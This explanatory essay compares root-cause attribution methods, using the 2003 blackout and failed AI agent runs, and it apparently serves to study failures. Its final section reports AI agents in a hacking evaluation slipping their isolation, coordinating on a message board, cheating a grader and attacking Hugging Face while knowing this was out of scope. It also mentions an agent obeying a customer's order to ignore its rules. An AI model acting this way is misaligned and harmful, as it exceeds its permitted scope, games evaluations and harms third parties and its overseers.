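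NERC's numbered list of causes includes both standing conditions and lapses on the day of the blackout. One standing condition was that FirstEnergy had no system to detect a failure of its alarms. One lapse came at 15:08 that afternoon, when the computer staff did not fully test the alarm software after restarting the server.

The trees are an example of a standing condition. At least twenty were growing under the Hanna–Juniper line, in the strip that FirstEnergy was supposed to keep clear, and investigators found the stump of a fourteen-year-old tree in the middle of the strip under the Star–South Canton line. But a study prepared for the Task Force found that FirstEnergy's tree management was within common industry practice, and that the common practice was inadequate. An investigator who stopped tracing causes at the first departure from usual practice, as many do, might therefore have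 overlooked the trees.

The conditions are the more useful half of the list for deciding what to repair, because fixing Eastlake 5 would have done little to prevent another large blackout. NERC found that tree contacts, poorly trained operators and a lack of reactive power had also featured in earlier large blackouts, including those of 1965 and 1996.

### Which event each criterion selects

The first error in the record is MISO's missing line status at 12:15. Like the mistyped file name in the invoice run, it was soon fixed. An analyst corrected it by about 13:00, but he had switched off the software's automatic schedule while he worked and forgot to switch it on again before going to lunch. The software did not run until somebody noticed at about 14:40, and a second missing line status then kept it from working properly until after 15:30. These faults left MISO unable to warn FirstEnergy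 in time, but they did not overload any equipment, so few people would call the first error the root cause.

An analyst who considers only FirstEnergy's own equipment would start with the Eastlake 5 generator. The grid was secure at 15:05, so earlier electrical conditions were not sufficient for a blackout. The Task Force concludes that none of them was a direct cause, but this does not follow, because the blackout might not have happened without them. A grid that can survive any one loss may collapse after three because a generator is missing. In a simulation, having Eastlake 5 running made a difference once the first line had tripped. NERC accepts that with Eastlake 5 in service the tree contacts might have happened later, and sees a remote possibility that they would not have happened at all. It is therefore uncertain whether the generator's absence passes the but-for test.

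The result of the but-for test for the first line, Harding–Chamberlin, depends on what is assumed to happen if it stays in service. If the other two lines still trip as recorded, some of the smaller lines are still overloaded, and the collapse might well have followed anyway. If events after 15:05 are instead allowed to change, Hanna–Juniper carries less power, stays cooler and sags less, so it might have missed its tree. NERC believes that the extra load from the first trip did make Hanna–Juniper sag enough to touch the tree. The Task Force blames the tree's height and says only that sag may have contributed. Star–South Canton was at risk even with Harding–Chamberlin in service, since it had already tripped briefly at 14:27, before either of the other two lines was out.

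Together, the three tree contacts pass the but-for test much more clearly than any single event does. NERC considers it extremely unlikely that all three lines would have tripped so close together if FirstEnergy had kept the trees clear. The test therefore better supports naming the group, or the neglected trees that explain all three contacts, as the cause. This result applies only to this blackout. Even with the trees cleared, the grid would have been exposed to a voltage collapse if Perry had tripped.

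The alarm failure is harder to judge because working alarms could have helped only if the operators had responded effectively. The operators would have known within moments that the first line was out. They could have tried to reconnect it, but it would probably have hit the tree again. Once all three lines were out, changing the output of generators would not have been enough. The operators would have had to shed load, and they had no effective procedure for doing so. The stalled alarm software passes the but-for test if the analyst assumes well-prepared operators, but it might not with the operators who were on duty.

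The latest moment at which action would have worked was about 15:46, though the Task Force had doubts about that time. No decisive event happened then. The nearest earlier one was the final trip of Star–South Canton at 15:41:35, after which Sammis–Star was overloaded. An analyst could also choose an omission, the failure to shed load, which resembles the skipped ledger check in the invoice run. The trip of Sammis–Star resembles the sending of the invoice. It is the natural choice if recovery must be possible before the event and impossible after it, but the line was already carrying 130% of its emergency rating, and its trip explains little about how the system reached that state.

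### Physics, a tested model and synchronised clocks

Few failures can be analyzed this way. The Task Force notes that "the bulk power system has no memory", meaning that what the grid can withstand next depends only on its current state. The investigators could therefore start a simulation at 15:05 without reproducing the morning. By contrast, someone who restarts an AI agent partway through a run has to restore everything it has read, then run it many times because it may act differently each time.

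The investigators also tested their model before relying on it. It covered more than 43,000 junctions and 57,000 lines across the eastern grid, and they spent thousands of hours adjusting it until it matched measurements at more than 1,500 places. On five important FirstEnergy lines, the calculated flow for 15:05 was within 4% of the recorded flow. This is good evidence that the simulations are reliable for the next hour, when the grid was changing one line at a time. The cascade involved rapid swings in power and voltage, which are much harder to model, and engineers were still analysing them when NERC published its report in July 2004.

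Putting the events in order was slow because few of the recorders were synchronised to a national standard, so NERC had to reconcile conflicting times for thousands of events. NERC asked grid operators on 17 August to keep their data and published a first sequence on 12 September. According to the Electricity Forum article, plotting just two or three seconds of the cascade took weeks. The Task Force later recommended that the industry be required to use synchronised recorders.

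The evidence about people was weaker. A control-room log records the loss of alarms at 14:14, but NERC concludes that somebody apparently added the entry later. FirstEnergy said its operators discovered the loss of Harding–Chamberlin after MISO called at 15:36, but the investigators found nothing in the logs or telephone transcripts to confirm this.

Power-flow models cannot show whether a well-informed operator would have cut power to a quarter of Cleveland and Akron on a calm summer afternoon. One of FirstEnergy's predecessors had shed load in Cleveland before, in June 1994, to avoid a voltage collapse. But the Task Force evidently thought operators might hesitate, because it recommended protecting those who shed load under approved guidelines from liability and retaliation.

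## Which step is the root cause if correcting any of several would have saved the run?

In the 2003 blackout, restoring only one of the first two lost lines would have left some of the smaller lines overloaded. In failed agent runs, by contrast, correcting any one of several mistakes would often have been enough to prevent the failure. In the invoice run, whose figures are invented, those mistakes are the misread total at step 4, the skipped ledger check at step 5 and the wrong invoice at step 6. An analyst who has to name one step needs a rule for choosing among them.

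### The decisive error

Many papers on agents take their rule from Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, the paper that introduced Who&When. Their definition is for a team of agents that take turns, so that exactly one agent acts at each step. It has four parts:

- *Outcome.* Z(τ) is 1 if the run τ fails and 0 if it succeeds.
- *Intervention.* The analyst takes a mistake that agent i made at step t and replaces it with a correct action. The earlier steps stay the same, and the analyst imagines the later actions "adjusted accordingly to ensure correctness". The result is a new run, τ′.
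- *Indicator.* Δ(i, t) is 1 if Z(τ) = 1 and Z(τ′) = 0, meaning that the original run failed and the corrected one succeeds. The mistake is then a *decisive error*. Otherwise Δ(i, t) is 0.
- *Tie-break.* If there are several decisive errors, the earliest is the root cause, and the agent that made it is the responsible agent.

This is the but-for test applied to one mistake at a time, and it doesn't require the mistake to make failure certain. *CORRECT* (2025) uses nearly the same formula but describes decisive errors as ones that "make successful task completion impossible", a much stronger requirement. The misreading at step 4 can satisfy the formula without fitting that description, because the agent still had a 0.60 chance of success afterward.

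### Three ways to continue the run

Whether a correction saves the run depends on the continuation. The table shows the result of correcting each mistake in the invoice run under each of the three continuations. The figures in brackets are the chances of success if the same agent acts again without the correction.

| Mistake corrected | Later steps as recorded | Same agent acts again | Ideal behaviour afterwards |
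|---|---|---|---|
| Step 2: wrong file name | Fails | 0.80 (0.80) | Succeeds |
| Step 4: gross total | Succeeds | 0.85 (0.60) | Succeeds |
| Step 5: skipped check | Fails | 0.90 (0.15) | Succeeds |
| Step 6: wrong invoice sent | Succeeds | 1.00 (0) | Succeeds |
| Step 8: false report | Fails | 0 (0) | Fails |

If the later steps stay as recorded, only correcting step 4 or step 6 would have saved the run. With step 5 corrected, the agent would run the check, learn that the total was wrong, and send it anyway, because sending that total is the next recorded action. The earlier but-for test counted the skipped check as a cause only because it let the agent act on the result.

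Even step 4 is a decisive error only if "as recorded" means that the agent sends whatever figure it has read. If step 6 must repeat the recorded amount exactly, the client receives the gross total regardless of what the agent read, and step 6 is the only decisive error. The formula in *CORRECT* replaces one step and shows no change to the others, so it comes close to this kind of continuation but doesn't settle the question.

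*ReCast* (2026) reruns the system from the corrected step and counts the error as decisive if the new run succeeds, which depends partly on luck. If an analyst corrects the mistyped file name at step 2 and lets the agent continue, the run succeeds 80% of the time. Step 2 would therefore usually count as decisive and, as the earliest mistake, as the root cause. But the run also succeeds 80% of the time if the analyst leaves the mistake in place and restarts after step 2. The correction doesn't improve the success rate, and an analyst can discover this only by also rerunning the system without it.

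*HPFA* defines the root cause even more loosely, as the earliest step where some replacement leads to success, whether or not the original step was a mistake. Three attempts at replacing step 1 would include at least one success 99% of the time, so step 1 would nearly always be the root cause. The paper's search procedure is supposed to carry out this definition, but it mostly avoids this problem. It compares the failed run with a successful run of the same task, works backwards from the successful answer to the last point the two runs share, and first tests the steps where the failed run departs from there. In the invoice run, the last shared point would probably be opening the right file at step 3, so the first candidate would be step 4.

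Zhang, Yin and colleagues describe the third continuation. Under it, the earliest rule selects step 2, as in the version that Qi and colleagues adapted. An ideal agent would also have succeeded without the correction to step 2, so the success comes from replacing the agent's later behaviour.

The annotators who labelled Who&When probably wouldn't have chosen step 2 either. Under their guideline, they were to choose the responsible agent first and then one of that agent's steps. If several agents had made mistakes, they were to choose the one with the most serious mistake, without being too strict. This is reasonable, but it is a different criterion from the formula. If one agent makes a small decisive error and another later makes a worse one, the root cause is the first error under the formula and the second under the guideline.

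The paper's instructions to language models use still other criteria. In one method, the model has to find the most critical mistake, while another method stops at the first step the model thinks contains an error that could hinder the task. Comparing a model's answer with a Who&When label may therefore mean comparing answers to two different questions.

Later papers have also changed what the definition assumes about the steps after the correction, while presenting the definition as established. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* lets those steps "unfold accordingly", without saying that they must be correct. A language model then judges whether the correction would have worked, and nobody reruns the agents. In *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) object to this common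 practice of defining a cause by what would have happened and then inferring it from the transcript. Rerunning the agents would at least force the analyst to decide who takes the later steps.

### The earliest error

The most obvious improvement to the earliest rule is to exclude errors that the agent repaired. *FALAT* (Rafi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) does this by labelling the relations between steps. One label marks a step that corrects an earlier one, and others distinguish steps that introduce an error from steps that only build on it. The mistyped file name is excluded because the agent opened the right file at step 3. The earliest rule then selects step 4 under all three continuations, provided that the analyst compares the same agent's results with and without each correction. This is a considerable advantage because the analyst no longer has to decide which continuation is right.

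The rule works only if at least one correction would save the run by itself. In a case of overdetermination, more than one error is enough to cause the failure, so if the later steps stay as recorded, correcting any one error doesn't save the run and no error is decisive. Rafi and colleagues allow for such joint causes by looking for the smallest set of steps that, if corrected together, would save the run.

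Zhang, Yin and colleagues adopt the rule that the earliest error takes priority, without much argument. *HPFA* justifies the rule on the grounds that later steps in need of repair are consequences of the first one. This is often true, as when an agent copies a wrong price into a budget and then into a report. It isn't true of the invoice run, where the agent skipped the ledger check for reasons unrelated to the misreading.

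*AGENTTRACE* (Wang, 2026) argues that early planning decisions shape everything after them, so early errors do disproportionate harm. Its program for finding root causes relies heavily on a step's position in the run, and it performs well on 550 artificial failures. But Wang built those failures by inserting one error into each run, and put 60% of the errors at step 2 or 3. The results show that the program can find errors placed this way, which is weak evidence that real root causes come early. Of the program's 28 misses, 12 were runs with more than one plausible root cause, which are the cases where an analyst most needs a good rule. In one of them, a bad search query at step 2 and an overly strict filter at step 3 had both contributed to the failure.

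The step where an error began can also differ from the steps where a correction would have helped. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* defines the origin as the earliest step where the state of the run went wrong in a way that led to the failure, and allows for it to differ from the decisive step in Who&When. The invoice run has one origin, at step 4, but the agent could have saved the run at any of three steps. An analyst looking for the origin therefore has a good reason to choose the earliest error, but the order of the steps is a weak reason to choose it when looking for the best opportunity to prevent the failure.

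The earliest-step rule is hardest to apply when an agent keeps repeating the same mistake. Qi and colleagues instruct a language model to blame the step that first introduced a flawed strategy, but also to prefer the first step where the agent had enough information to do better. These instructions can conflict. Suppose an agent searches a database, finds nothing, and repeats the search twenty times. The first search was reasonable, and the mistake was to continue once it was clear that the search did not work. The second instruction suits this case better, but the model still has to decide when the evidence became clear.

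Some methods use other tie-breaks. When several errors qualify, *DeFA* (2026) has a language model compare how directly each one explains the failure, how good the evidence for it is, and whether a correct alternative was feasible at the time. In one example from Who&When, an agent retrieves a table of film rankings at step 12, a second agent uses it to compare two rankings at step 16, and the team gives the resulting count at step 19. *DeFA* selects step 16, which matches the human label.

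*From Flat Logs to Causal Graphs* (2026) prefers the earliest step when an error spreads through data, but it also breaks ties in favour of the first point that blocks recovery. In the invoice run, the first preference leads to step 4 and the second to step 6.

### The largest fall in the chance of success

The rule that Shen and colleagues use selects step 5 of the invoice run, where the chance of success falls by 0.45. The mistyped file name needs no special treatment because it did not lower that chance.

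The falls at each step add up to the whole loss, which is 0.80 here. An analyst can report that the misreading accounts for a quarter of the loss and the skipped check for a little over half, which is more informative than naming one step. A step that improves the agent's prospects has a negative share.

The rule compares each action with what the agent would have done on average at that point. Comparing it with the correct action instead would give gains of 0.25 at step 4, 0.75 at step 5 and 1.00 at step 6. That measure tends to favour late steps, because less can go wrong after a late correction, and using the agent's average avoids this bias.

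There is some evidence that the largest fall is useful for deciding when to abandon a run. Shen and colleagues calculated that stopping each failing run at its largest fall and restarting the task with the remaining steps would raise expected success on the affected tasks from 0.44 to 0.56. Restarting instead at steps that language models had marked as the first mistake would lower expected success by 0.03 to 0.08 compared with no restarts. The comparison favors the largest-fall rule because it assumes that the rule never restarts a run that was going to succeed, while the models marked mistakes in some successful runs too.

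The same experiment suggests that the first apparent mistake is often not the step where the chance of success falls most. Shen and colleagues measured that chance before and after 95 steps that the models had marked, and found no fall at 64 of them. Most of these measurements probably used too few restarts to rule out a small fall, but they would usually have shown a large one. The largest falls tended to come at steps that looked harmless. In 35 of the 47 failed runs, the largest fall came at or before the agent's first edit to the code, usually at a step where the agent read something.

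One weakness of the largest-fall rule is that its verdict depends on what the agent would have done in other runs. Suppose the agent were the same except that it always skipped the ledger check after reading the gross total. Its chance of success would be 0.71 before step 4 (0.8 × 0.85 + 0.2 × 0.15) and already 0.15 after the misreading. The fall would be 0.56 at step 4 and zero at step 5, so the root cause would move to step 4. The skipped check would get no blame because the agent always skipped it in this situation, even though the mistakes in this run would be exactly the same.

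The rule also favours the later of two errors that cause a failure together. Suppose a run fails only if two independent errors both occur, each with probability p. The chance of success is 1 − p² at the start, 1 − p after the first error, and 0 after the second. The first error therefore lowers the chance of success by p(1 − p) and the second by 1 − p, which is 1/p times as much. If each error occurs one time in five, the falls are 0.16 and 0.80. The rule always selects the second error, even though the two are equally likely and equally necessary. This partly explains the large fall at step 5 of the invoice run, where the skipped check did so much harm only because the agent had already misread the total.

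### The latest step at which acting again helps

Another rule selects the last point at which the agent could still have rescued the run. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) bases a method on this rule that doesn't require the analyst to know the correct action. The analyst keeps the recorded actions before a chosen step, has the same agent choose again at that step, and lets it continue to the end. Shah calls this redrawing the step from the same policy. After many repetitions, the analyst compares the share of bad outcomes with the recorded outcome and calculates a confidence interval, a range of plausible values for the difference.

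Redrawing any of steps 1 to 4 of the invoice run leads to success 80% of the time. The success rate is 60% for step 5, 15% for step 6, and 0% for step 8. Compared with the recorded run, which failed, redrawing any of steps 1 to 3 appears to help as much as redrawing step 4 and more than redrawing step 5, although the agent did nothing at steps 1 to 3 that harmed the run.

Like correcting step 2, they appear to help because the agent gets a fresh attempt at every later step. The analyst would see the improvement even if the agent repeated exactly what it did at step 1, so the size of the improvement can't identify the cause.

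Shah selects the latest step for which the confidence interval excludes zero and calls it the point of commitment. In the invoice run, with enough repetitions, this is step 6. Shen and colleagues instead select the largest fall in the chance of success between neighbouring steps. Both rules use the same information, because the success rate after redrawing a step is the chance of success before it.

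The rule works well on the example Shah uses to motivate it. A customer tells a support agent to ignore its rules and issue a full refund. The agent looks up the order, decides to give the refund, issues it, and writes a polite confirmation. Shah argues that blaming the step that issued the refund would be a category error, since that step followed mechanically from the decision. If the agent nearly always issues a refund once it has decided to, redrawing the issuing step rarely changes the outcome, so the rule picks the decision as the root cause.

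The rule works less well on the invoice run. The agent has a small chance of noticing the wrong total just before it sends the invoice, and that is enough for the rule to select the sending as the root cause. Shah wanted to avoid blaming this kind of step, which only carries out an earlier decision.

The verdict also depends on the number of replays. If step 6 has a 15% success rate, ten replays will all fail about one time in five (0.85¹⁰ ≈ 0.20). The step will then seem to make no difference, and the verdict will move to step 5. The same happens if only one replay succeeds, because the confidence interval still includes zero. Shah calculates this interval by bootstrapping, which means repeatedly resampling the observed results. A standard 95% bootstrap interval excludes zero only if at least four replays succeed. That happens about one time in twenty with ten replays, and about nineteen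 times in twenty with fifty. For the same run, an analyst will therefore usually name step 5 after ten replays and step 6 after fifty.

Shah tested the method on artificial models with known causes. In one, the middle of three steps determined the outcome, and the method identified it. But redrawing the step after it had no significant effect, so this test did not cover the harder case in which redrawing a later step still has a small chance of changing the outcome. In a second model, the failure required two errors together, and Shah used a different method to divide the credit between them. Pakhomov and Nijkamp point out that these two models are the only validation, so it isn't yet clear how the rule performs on real agents.

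### Errors passed on in instructions

When several agents share a task, one often tells another what to do. If the instruction is wrong and the second agent follows it, correcting either agent's step might save the run. Zhang, Feng and colleagues wrote decision rules for such cases in LongRCA Bench. They use the earliest rule, but restrict it to steps that introduced an error:

- If the instruction already contains the decisive error and the recipient carries it out without repairing it, the instruction is the root cause.
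- If the recipient departs from the instruction, or adds an error that the instruction did not contain, the recipient's step is the root cause.
- An error that some agent corrects before the end of the run does not count.
- A verifier that misses an error does not replace the step that introduced it, although the analyst may mention the omission as context.
- The task itself can be the root cause only if its instructions explicitly contradict the official test of success, and the analyst must cite both texts.
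- If several candidates remain, the earliest one that the record supports is the root cause.

Suppose a planning agent in the invoice run had told a second agent to bill the client for the gross total. The instruction would be the root cause, even though the second agent could have compared it with the request. If the planner had asked for the net total and the second agent had read the gross total instead, the root cause would be the misreading at step 4. The skipped ledger check would not be the root cause in either case, because skipping it only left an existing error uncaught.

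The rules about instructions affect many verdicts. The annotators marked an instruction as the root cause in 41 of a sample of 80 software and command-line runs whose records included instructions between agents. In one of the benchmark's software runs, which has 162 steps, an agent at step 27 asked for new code to read a list of software packages but did not ask the recipient to connect it to the existing function that needed the result. The annotators marked step 27 as the root cause. In a travel-planning run of the same length, with no recorded instructions between agents, an agent could not find suitable accommodation and proposed at step 84 to use estimated average prices instead. The annotators marked that proposal as the root cause.

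These rules are more practical than replay because an analyst can apply them by reading the record. They are harder to apply when an instruction is vague. If the planner had written only "bill the total", and the file listed both a gross and a net figure, it would be unclear whether the instruction contained an error or the recipient had departed from it. The analyst would have to decide, without guidance from the rules, whether the planner should have been more specific or the recipient should have looked at the original request.

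## Who or what is responsible when several errors cause a failure together?

Sometimes no single correction would have saved the run. Suppose the agent in the invented invoice run misreads the total and skips the ledger check as before, but also picks the wrong client from the address book just before step 6. The run succeeds only if the right client receives the right amount, and the ledger check covers amounts but not addresses, so both the amount and the client would need correcting.

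Let M = 1 if the invoice has the wrong amount, C = 1 if it goes to the wrong client, and F = 1 if the run fails. Then F = max(M, C), the same equation as for the fire in the dry forest. If the later steps stay as recorded, the run still fails when only one error is corrected, because the invoice either goes to the wrong client or has the wrong amount. Neither error is decisive, so a rule that picks the earliest decisive error selects neither.

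An analyst could still get a single answer by replacing the whole invoice at step 6, but that makes two corrections at once. Rerunning the agent from step 4 has a similar effect, because the agent gets another chance to choose the right client. The largest-fall rule selects a single step, but it gives the wrong client very little weight. The chance of success had already fallen to 0.15 by then, so the second error could lower it by at most 0.15.

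The alternatives are to divide the responsibility among the errors or to name a set of them.

### Equal shares

The best-known way to divide responsibility is the *Shapley value*, which the economist Lloyd Shapley devised for dividing the winnings of a game among its players. The analyst starts from a run without any of the errors, puts them back one at a time, and records how much each one adds to the failure. These amounts usually depend on the order, so the analyst repeats the process for every possible order and averages the amounts for each error.

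When a wrong amount and a wrong client are each enough to cause failure, averaging over the two orders in which they can be introduced assigns each error half the responsibility. If the wrong amount comes first, it turns success into failure and scores 1, and the wrong client then scores 0 because the system has already failed. In the other order, the scores are reversed.

In the original invoice run, the failure occurred only because the misreading and the skipped check happened together. If the misreading is added first, it contributes 0 because the check catches it, and the skipped check then contributes 1. In the other order, the skipped check contributes 0 and the misreading contributes 1. Averaged over the two orders, each error again gets one half.

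Suppose we add the errors one at a time, blame the one that triggers the failure, and average the blame over every possible order. The first error added gets all the blame if each is enough to cause the failure, and the last does if all are needed. Each error comes first as often as it comes last, so both cases split the blame equally, with two errors getting half each and ten getting a tenth each. But the two cases call for different repairs. If each error is enough, preventing the failure requires fixing all of them, whereas if all are needed, fixing any one is sufficient.

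Shapley values are appealing because they add up to the total effect. Effects measured by testing one step at a time may not, as Shah showed with an artificial three-step model in which a failure requires errors at both of the first two steps. The exact total effect is 1 − q² = 0.91, which implies that a redrawn step goes wrong with probability q = 0.3. Redrawing the first step also redraws the second, so it lowers the failure rate from 1 to 0.09, an effect of 0.91. Redrawing only the second lowers the rate to 0.30, an effect of 0.70. These two effects add up to 1.61, far more than the total effect.

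The exact Shapley value of each of those two steps is half the total, or 0.455. Shah's program estimated 0.44 and 0.45, with about 0 for the irrelevant third step, and the unrounded estimates summed to 0.909. So the program estimates Shapley values accurately when somebody has built the model and knows the answer. This accuracy doesn't show that equal shares correctly describe a joint failure.

Calculating the values exactly also takes a lot of computation, because the analyst needs the failure rate for every subset of the steps, and each rate takes many replays. Ten steps have 1,024 subsets, and a run of 145 steps, the median in LongRCA Bench, has more than 10⁴³. Shah therefore samples random orders of the steps, pairs each with its reverse to reduce noise, and stops at a fixed budget. If a subset comes up twice, the program measures its failure rate again, because reusing the old figure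 would make the results look more certain than they are. Shah intends the method for occasional use on request, and only with simulated tools, because each replay with real tools would repeat actions such as sending an invoice.

A search can take much less computation when only a few steps matter. In *Counterfactual Debugging the World Model Transfer Gap*, Li, Lee and colleagues study programs that learned to act in a simulated world and then do worse in a slightly different one. In one example, a program that scored 21 points at the video game Pong scored 15 when the screen sometimes went black. The blackouts occurred at 15 of roughly 1,750 steps, and only two of them caused the lost points. The search splits the run in half, estimates a Shapley value for each half, discards any part whose value is negligible, and splits what remains. It isolates the two blackouts after 11 rounds.

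This shortcut assumes that the steps that matter all push the outcome in the same direction. Li and colleagues consider that natural for errors in a simulated world, which tend to compound. The assumption is less safe for agents, which often repair their own mistakes. If a stretch of a run contains both a harmful step and a helpful one, its value could be near zero, and the search would discard both steps.

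### Counting the changes

In *Responsibility and Blame*, Chockler and Halpern propose a measure that does distinguish the two cases. An event's *degree of responsibility* is 0 if the event was not a cause of the outcome. If it was, the degree is 1/(k + 1), where k is the smallest number of other things that would have to change before the outcome depended on this event alone.

When the wrong amount and the wrong client are each enough to cause the failure, correcting one prevents it only if the other has also been corrected. So k = 1, and each error has a degree of responsibility of 1/2. When the misreading and the skipped check are both needed for the failure, correcting either one prevents it, so k = 0 and each has a degree of 1.

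Their example is an election with eleven voters. If the winner gets all eleven votes, five other people would have to switch sides before any one vote was decisive, so each voter has a degree of responsibility of 1/6. If the winner gets six votes to five, each of the six who voted for the winner has a degree of 1. The table compares this measure with the Shapley value.

| Case | Shapley value of each | Degree of responsibility of each |
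|---|---|---|
| Two errors, each enough | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Two errors, both needed | 1/2 | 1 |
| The winner's voters, 11–0 | 1/11 | 1/6 |
| The winner's voters, 6–5 | 1/6 | 1 |

Degrees of responsibility are not shares, and they don't have to add up to 1. In these examples, a degree of 1 means that one correction would prevent the outcome, 1/2 means that it would take two, and 1/6 means that it would take six. This count is probably more useful to a developer than a share. The degree can also measure how well a system tolerates faults. If any one of three components is enough to keep a system working, each has a degree of 1/3 for the system's success, and the system survives the loss of any two.

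The measure can also miss differences in importance, as it does when the wrong amount is split into the two errors behind it. Let G = 1 for the misreading and K = 1 for the skipped check, as before. Then F = max(C, min(G, K)). The outcome can be made to depend on any one of the three errors by correcting one other, so all three have a degree of 1/2. But the wrong client matters more, because any successful repair has to correct it, while the developer can fix the amount by correcting either the misreading or the skipped check. The Shapley values reflect this difference. The wrong client turns success into failure in four of the six possible orders and gets 2/3, and the other two errors get 1/6 each.

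The degree of responsibility also depends on the model, as all verdicts about causes do. Suppose again that Suzy's rock shatters the bottle just before Billy's arrives. In a model with variables only for the throws and the shattering, her throw has a degree of 1/2. If the model also records whether Billy's rock hit, her degree rises to 1, because the analyst can hold fixed that it did not. If the analyst then rules out as unreasonable the case where Billy throws at a standing bottle and misses, because his aim was perfect, Suzy's degree goes back to 1/2. Chockler (2016) reports in *Causality and Responsibility for Formal Verification and Beyond*, a review of later work, that the measure matches how people allocate responsibility, but only qualitatively.

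Neither measure accounts for what anybody knew. Chockler and Halpern therefore define a *degree of blame*, which averages a person's degree of responsibility over the situations they considered possible before acting. If ten marksmen fire at a prisoner and nobody knows which one has the only live bullet, the marksman with that bullet has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the others have 0, but each has a degree of blame of 1/10.

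Blame then depends largely on whose beliefs the analyst uses. A doctor who has never heard of a drug's side effects gets no blame for a death from those effects, unless the court considers what the doctor should have known. The same dispute could arise about the invoice. If two clients have nearly identical names, the agent may have had no reason to suspect the address, and its blame would be close to zero. An auditor might answer that the agent should have looked up the client's number. Chockler and Halpern do not present either measure as a theory of moral responsibility, since both measures leave out the person's intentions and available alternatives.

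### Naming a set

An analyst who wants to repair the system may not need numbers, only a list of what to fix. Rafi and colleagues look for the smallest joint correction, which in the altered invoice run could be either the client and the misreading or the client and the skipped check. The analyst therefore still has to choose among several candidates, though the problem is milder.

In *SIRCA*, Jiang, Lin and colleagues (2026) built a program that returns a set of steps without rerunning the agent. It starts from a user's complaint, for example that the agent used 40 for a setting that the configuration file gives as 42. A language model reads earlier steps and decides which one introduced the error, which ones passed it on, and whether the agent failed to do something it should have. The program then draws a graph of how the error reached the user.

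Next, a language model suggests up to four hypothetical repairs, each of which may change several steps. The program tries every combination of up to three repairs by deleting the repaired steps from the graph. A combination qualifies if it blocks at least 80% of the estimated flow of error to the complaint and the language model judges it sufficient.

Correcting an error can prevent the failure without blocking every route by which error reaches the complaint. If two errors are both needed for the failure and reach the complaint by separate routes, correcting either one would prevent the failure but leave the other's route in the graph open. The program would then probably name both errors, just as it would if either alone could cause the failure, so, like the Shapley value, it seems unable to distinguish the two cases.

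The program has had modest results so far. Jiang and colleagues tested it on 50 runs of agents that manage wireless networks. People had labelled each run with one or more root causes. The program found 36% of the labelled steps in an average run, compared with about 27% for the better of two simpler methods. But only about 20% of the steps it returned were labelled causes, compared with about 23% for each of the simpler methods. A method that may return several steps can find more causes simply by returning more steps, and this probably explains some of the improvement.

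Larger benchmarks are little help in judging such methods. Who&When has only one labelled step per run, so Jiang's group had to cut the program's answers down to a single step to test it there. If two errors were each enough to cause a failure, a method that correctly named both would get no credit for the second.

### Seven hundred agents

Responsibility is hardest to divide when many agents act together. In July 2026, AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, while OpenAI was testing their hacking ability. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, investigated at OpenAI's offices with a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, and published its findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents, each a separate run, from one another. About 1,200 of them found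 a way to exchange messages on an improvised board, and about 700 of those went on to take part in the attack.

Several agents look at first like candidates for the root cause. One founded the main message board and handed its work to another, which sent about 10% of all the assignments on the board while it was active. Of 30 agents that METR sampled at random, 9 had received work that traced back to this coordinator. Another agent made two of the discoveries that made it possible to get into Hugging Face.

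The founder almost certainly fails the but-for test. Other agents had set up a different board about five hours earlier, and the founder did not know about it. OpenAI also came close to testing this by accident. On 6 July it replaced the system that agents had been using in June to leave each other messages, which erased everything they had written. By 8 July, a new batch of agents was exchanging messages again.

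The coordinator is not a much better candidate. It organised a lot of work on cheating in the test, but METR does not consider it a main coordinator of the attack. METR also had AI agents classify the apparent motives of 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour. Only 25 appeared to be motivated by an assignment or a division of labour, while 97 appeared to want access to the scoring program or information about it. The agent that made the two discoveries is the strongest candidate, since hundreds of others turned to the attack after it shared the second one. But other agents were also looking for a way in, and nobody knows whether one of them would have found it a few hours later.

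The formal measures do not identify a single responsible agent. Suppose, for illustration, that any 100 of the 700 agents would have been enough to carry out the attack. Then 600 others would have had to drop out before any one agent's participation mattered, so each agent's degree of responsibility is 1/601. If the 700 agents are the only players, each has a Shapley value of 1/700. Both figures are close to zero, although something was plainly responsible for the attack.

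Treating the 700 agents as independent voters is misleading because, according to METR, about 95% of them were copies of a single research model. Nearly all the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that OpenAI had released to the public. If the analyst adds a variable for the research model's tendency to join in, changing that one variable removes about 665 of the 700 participants. The remaining 35 are too few to meet the invented threshold, so the tendency has a degree of responsibility of 1. When the agents are copies of one model, it makes more sense to attribute the failure to the model, or to whatever made it behave that way, than to any one run.

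Ignorance would not be much of an excuse for the agents, who often acknowledged that they were acting outside their task in the transcripts that METR checked for this. One reasoned that the break-in was out of scope but that it should continue because its task was impossible and its peers were taking part. METR did find an agent that refused to join, which suggests that the tendency to take part was strong but could be resisted.

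METR itself did not name a root cause. Its nearest approach to one is its answer to the question of whether the test contributed to the behaviour, and there it lists conditions:

- The designers of the test estimate that about 30–40% of its tasks are impossible to solve in the intended way, which they had not planned. An impossible task drives an agent to look for ways to cheat.
- The subject of the tasks drew agents towards a shared internal system, where they noticed each other.
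- OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents at the same time, and some had budgets large enough to run for many days.
- The agents had read about the test and believed that a grader would check how they had obtained their answers.

As METR understands it, OpenAI's version of the test made no such check. The agents therefore worked hard to get around a check that did not exist, and many of them attacked Hugging Face hoping to learn more about the check.

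These are standing conditions, like most of the causes that the Task Force listed for the 2003 blackout, and METR doesn't rank them. They are also only part of the explanation. OpenAI had asked METR to add the question about the test, and the two agreed to leave out how the behaviour arose in training and how well OpenAI's safeguards worked. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR had called a month earlier for investigations that would trace the motives behind such incidents to both training and deployment. Those are where a developer would most expect to find a cause that lasts beyond one test. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* describes the company's own inquiry into why the safeguards failed, but a company has obvious reasons to judge itself leniently.

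The evidence has a further weakness. METR had about 1,300 transcripts, most of them extremely long, and only six days on site. It delegated most of the reading to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, the same model that had taken part in the attack. METR caught these agents making mistakes and adopting the point of view of the agents they were reading about, and it did not have time to check the classification of motives in detail. The broad picture is probably still right, because it rests on many messages and transcripts that agree, but the finer claims about who influenced whom are less certain.

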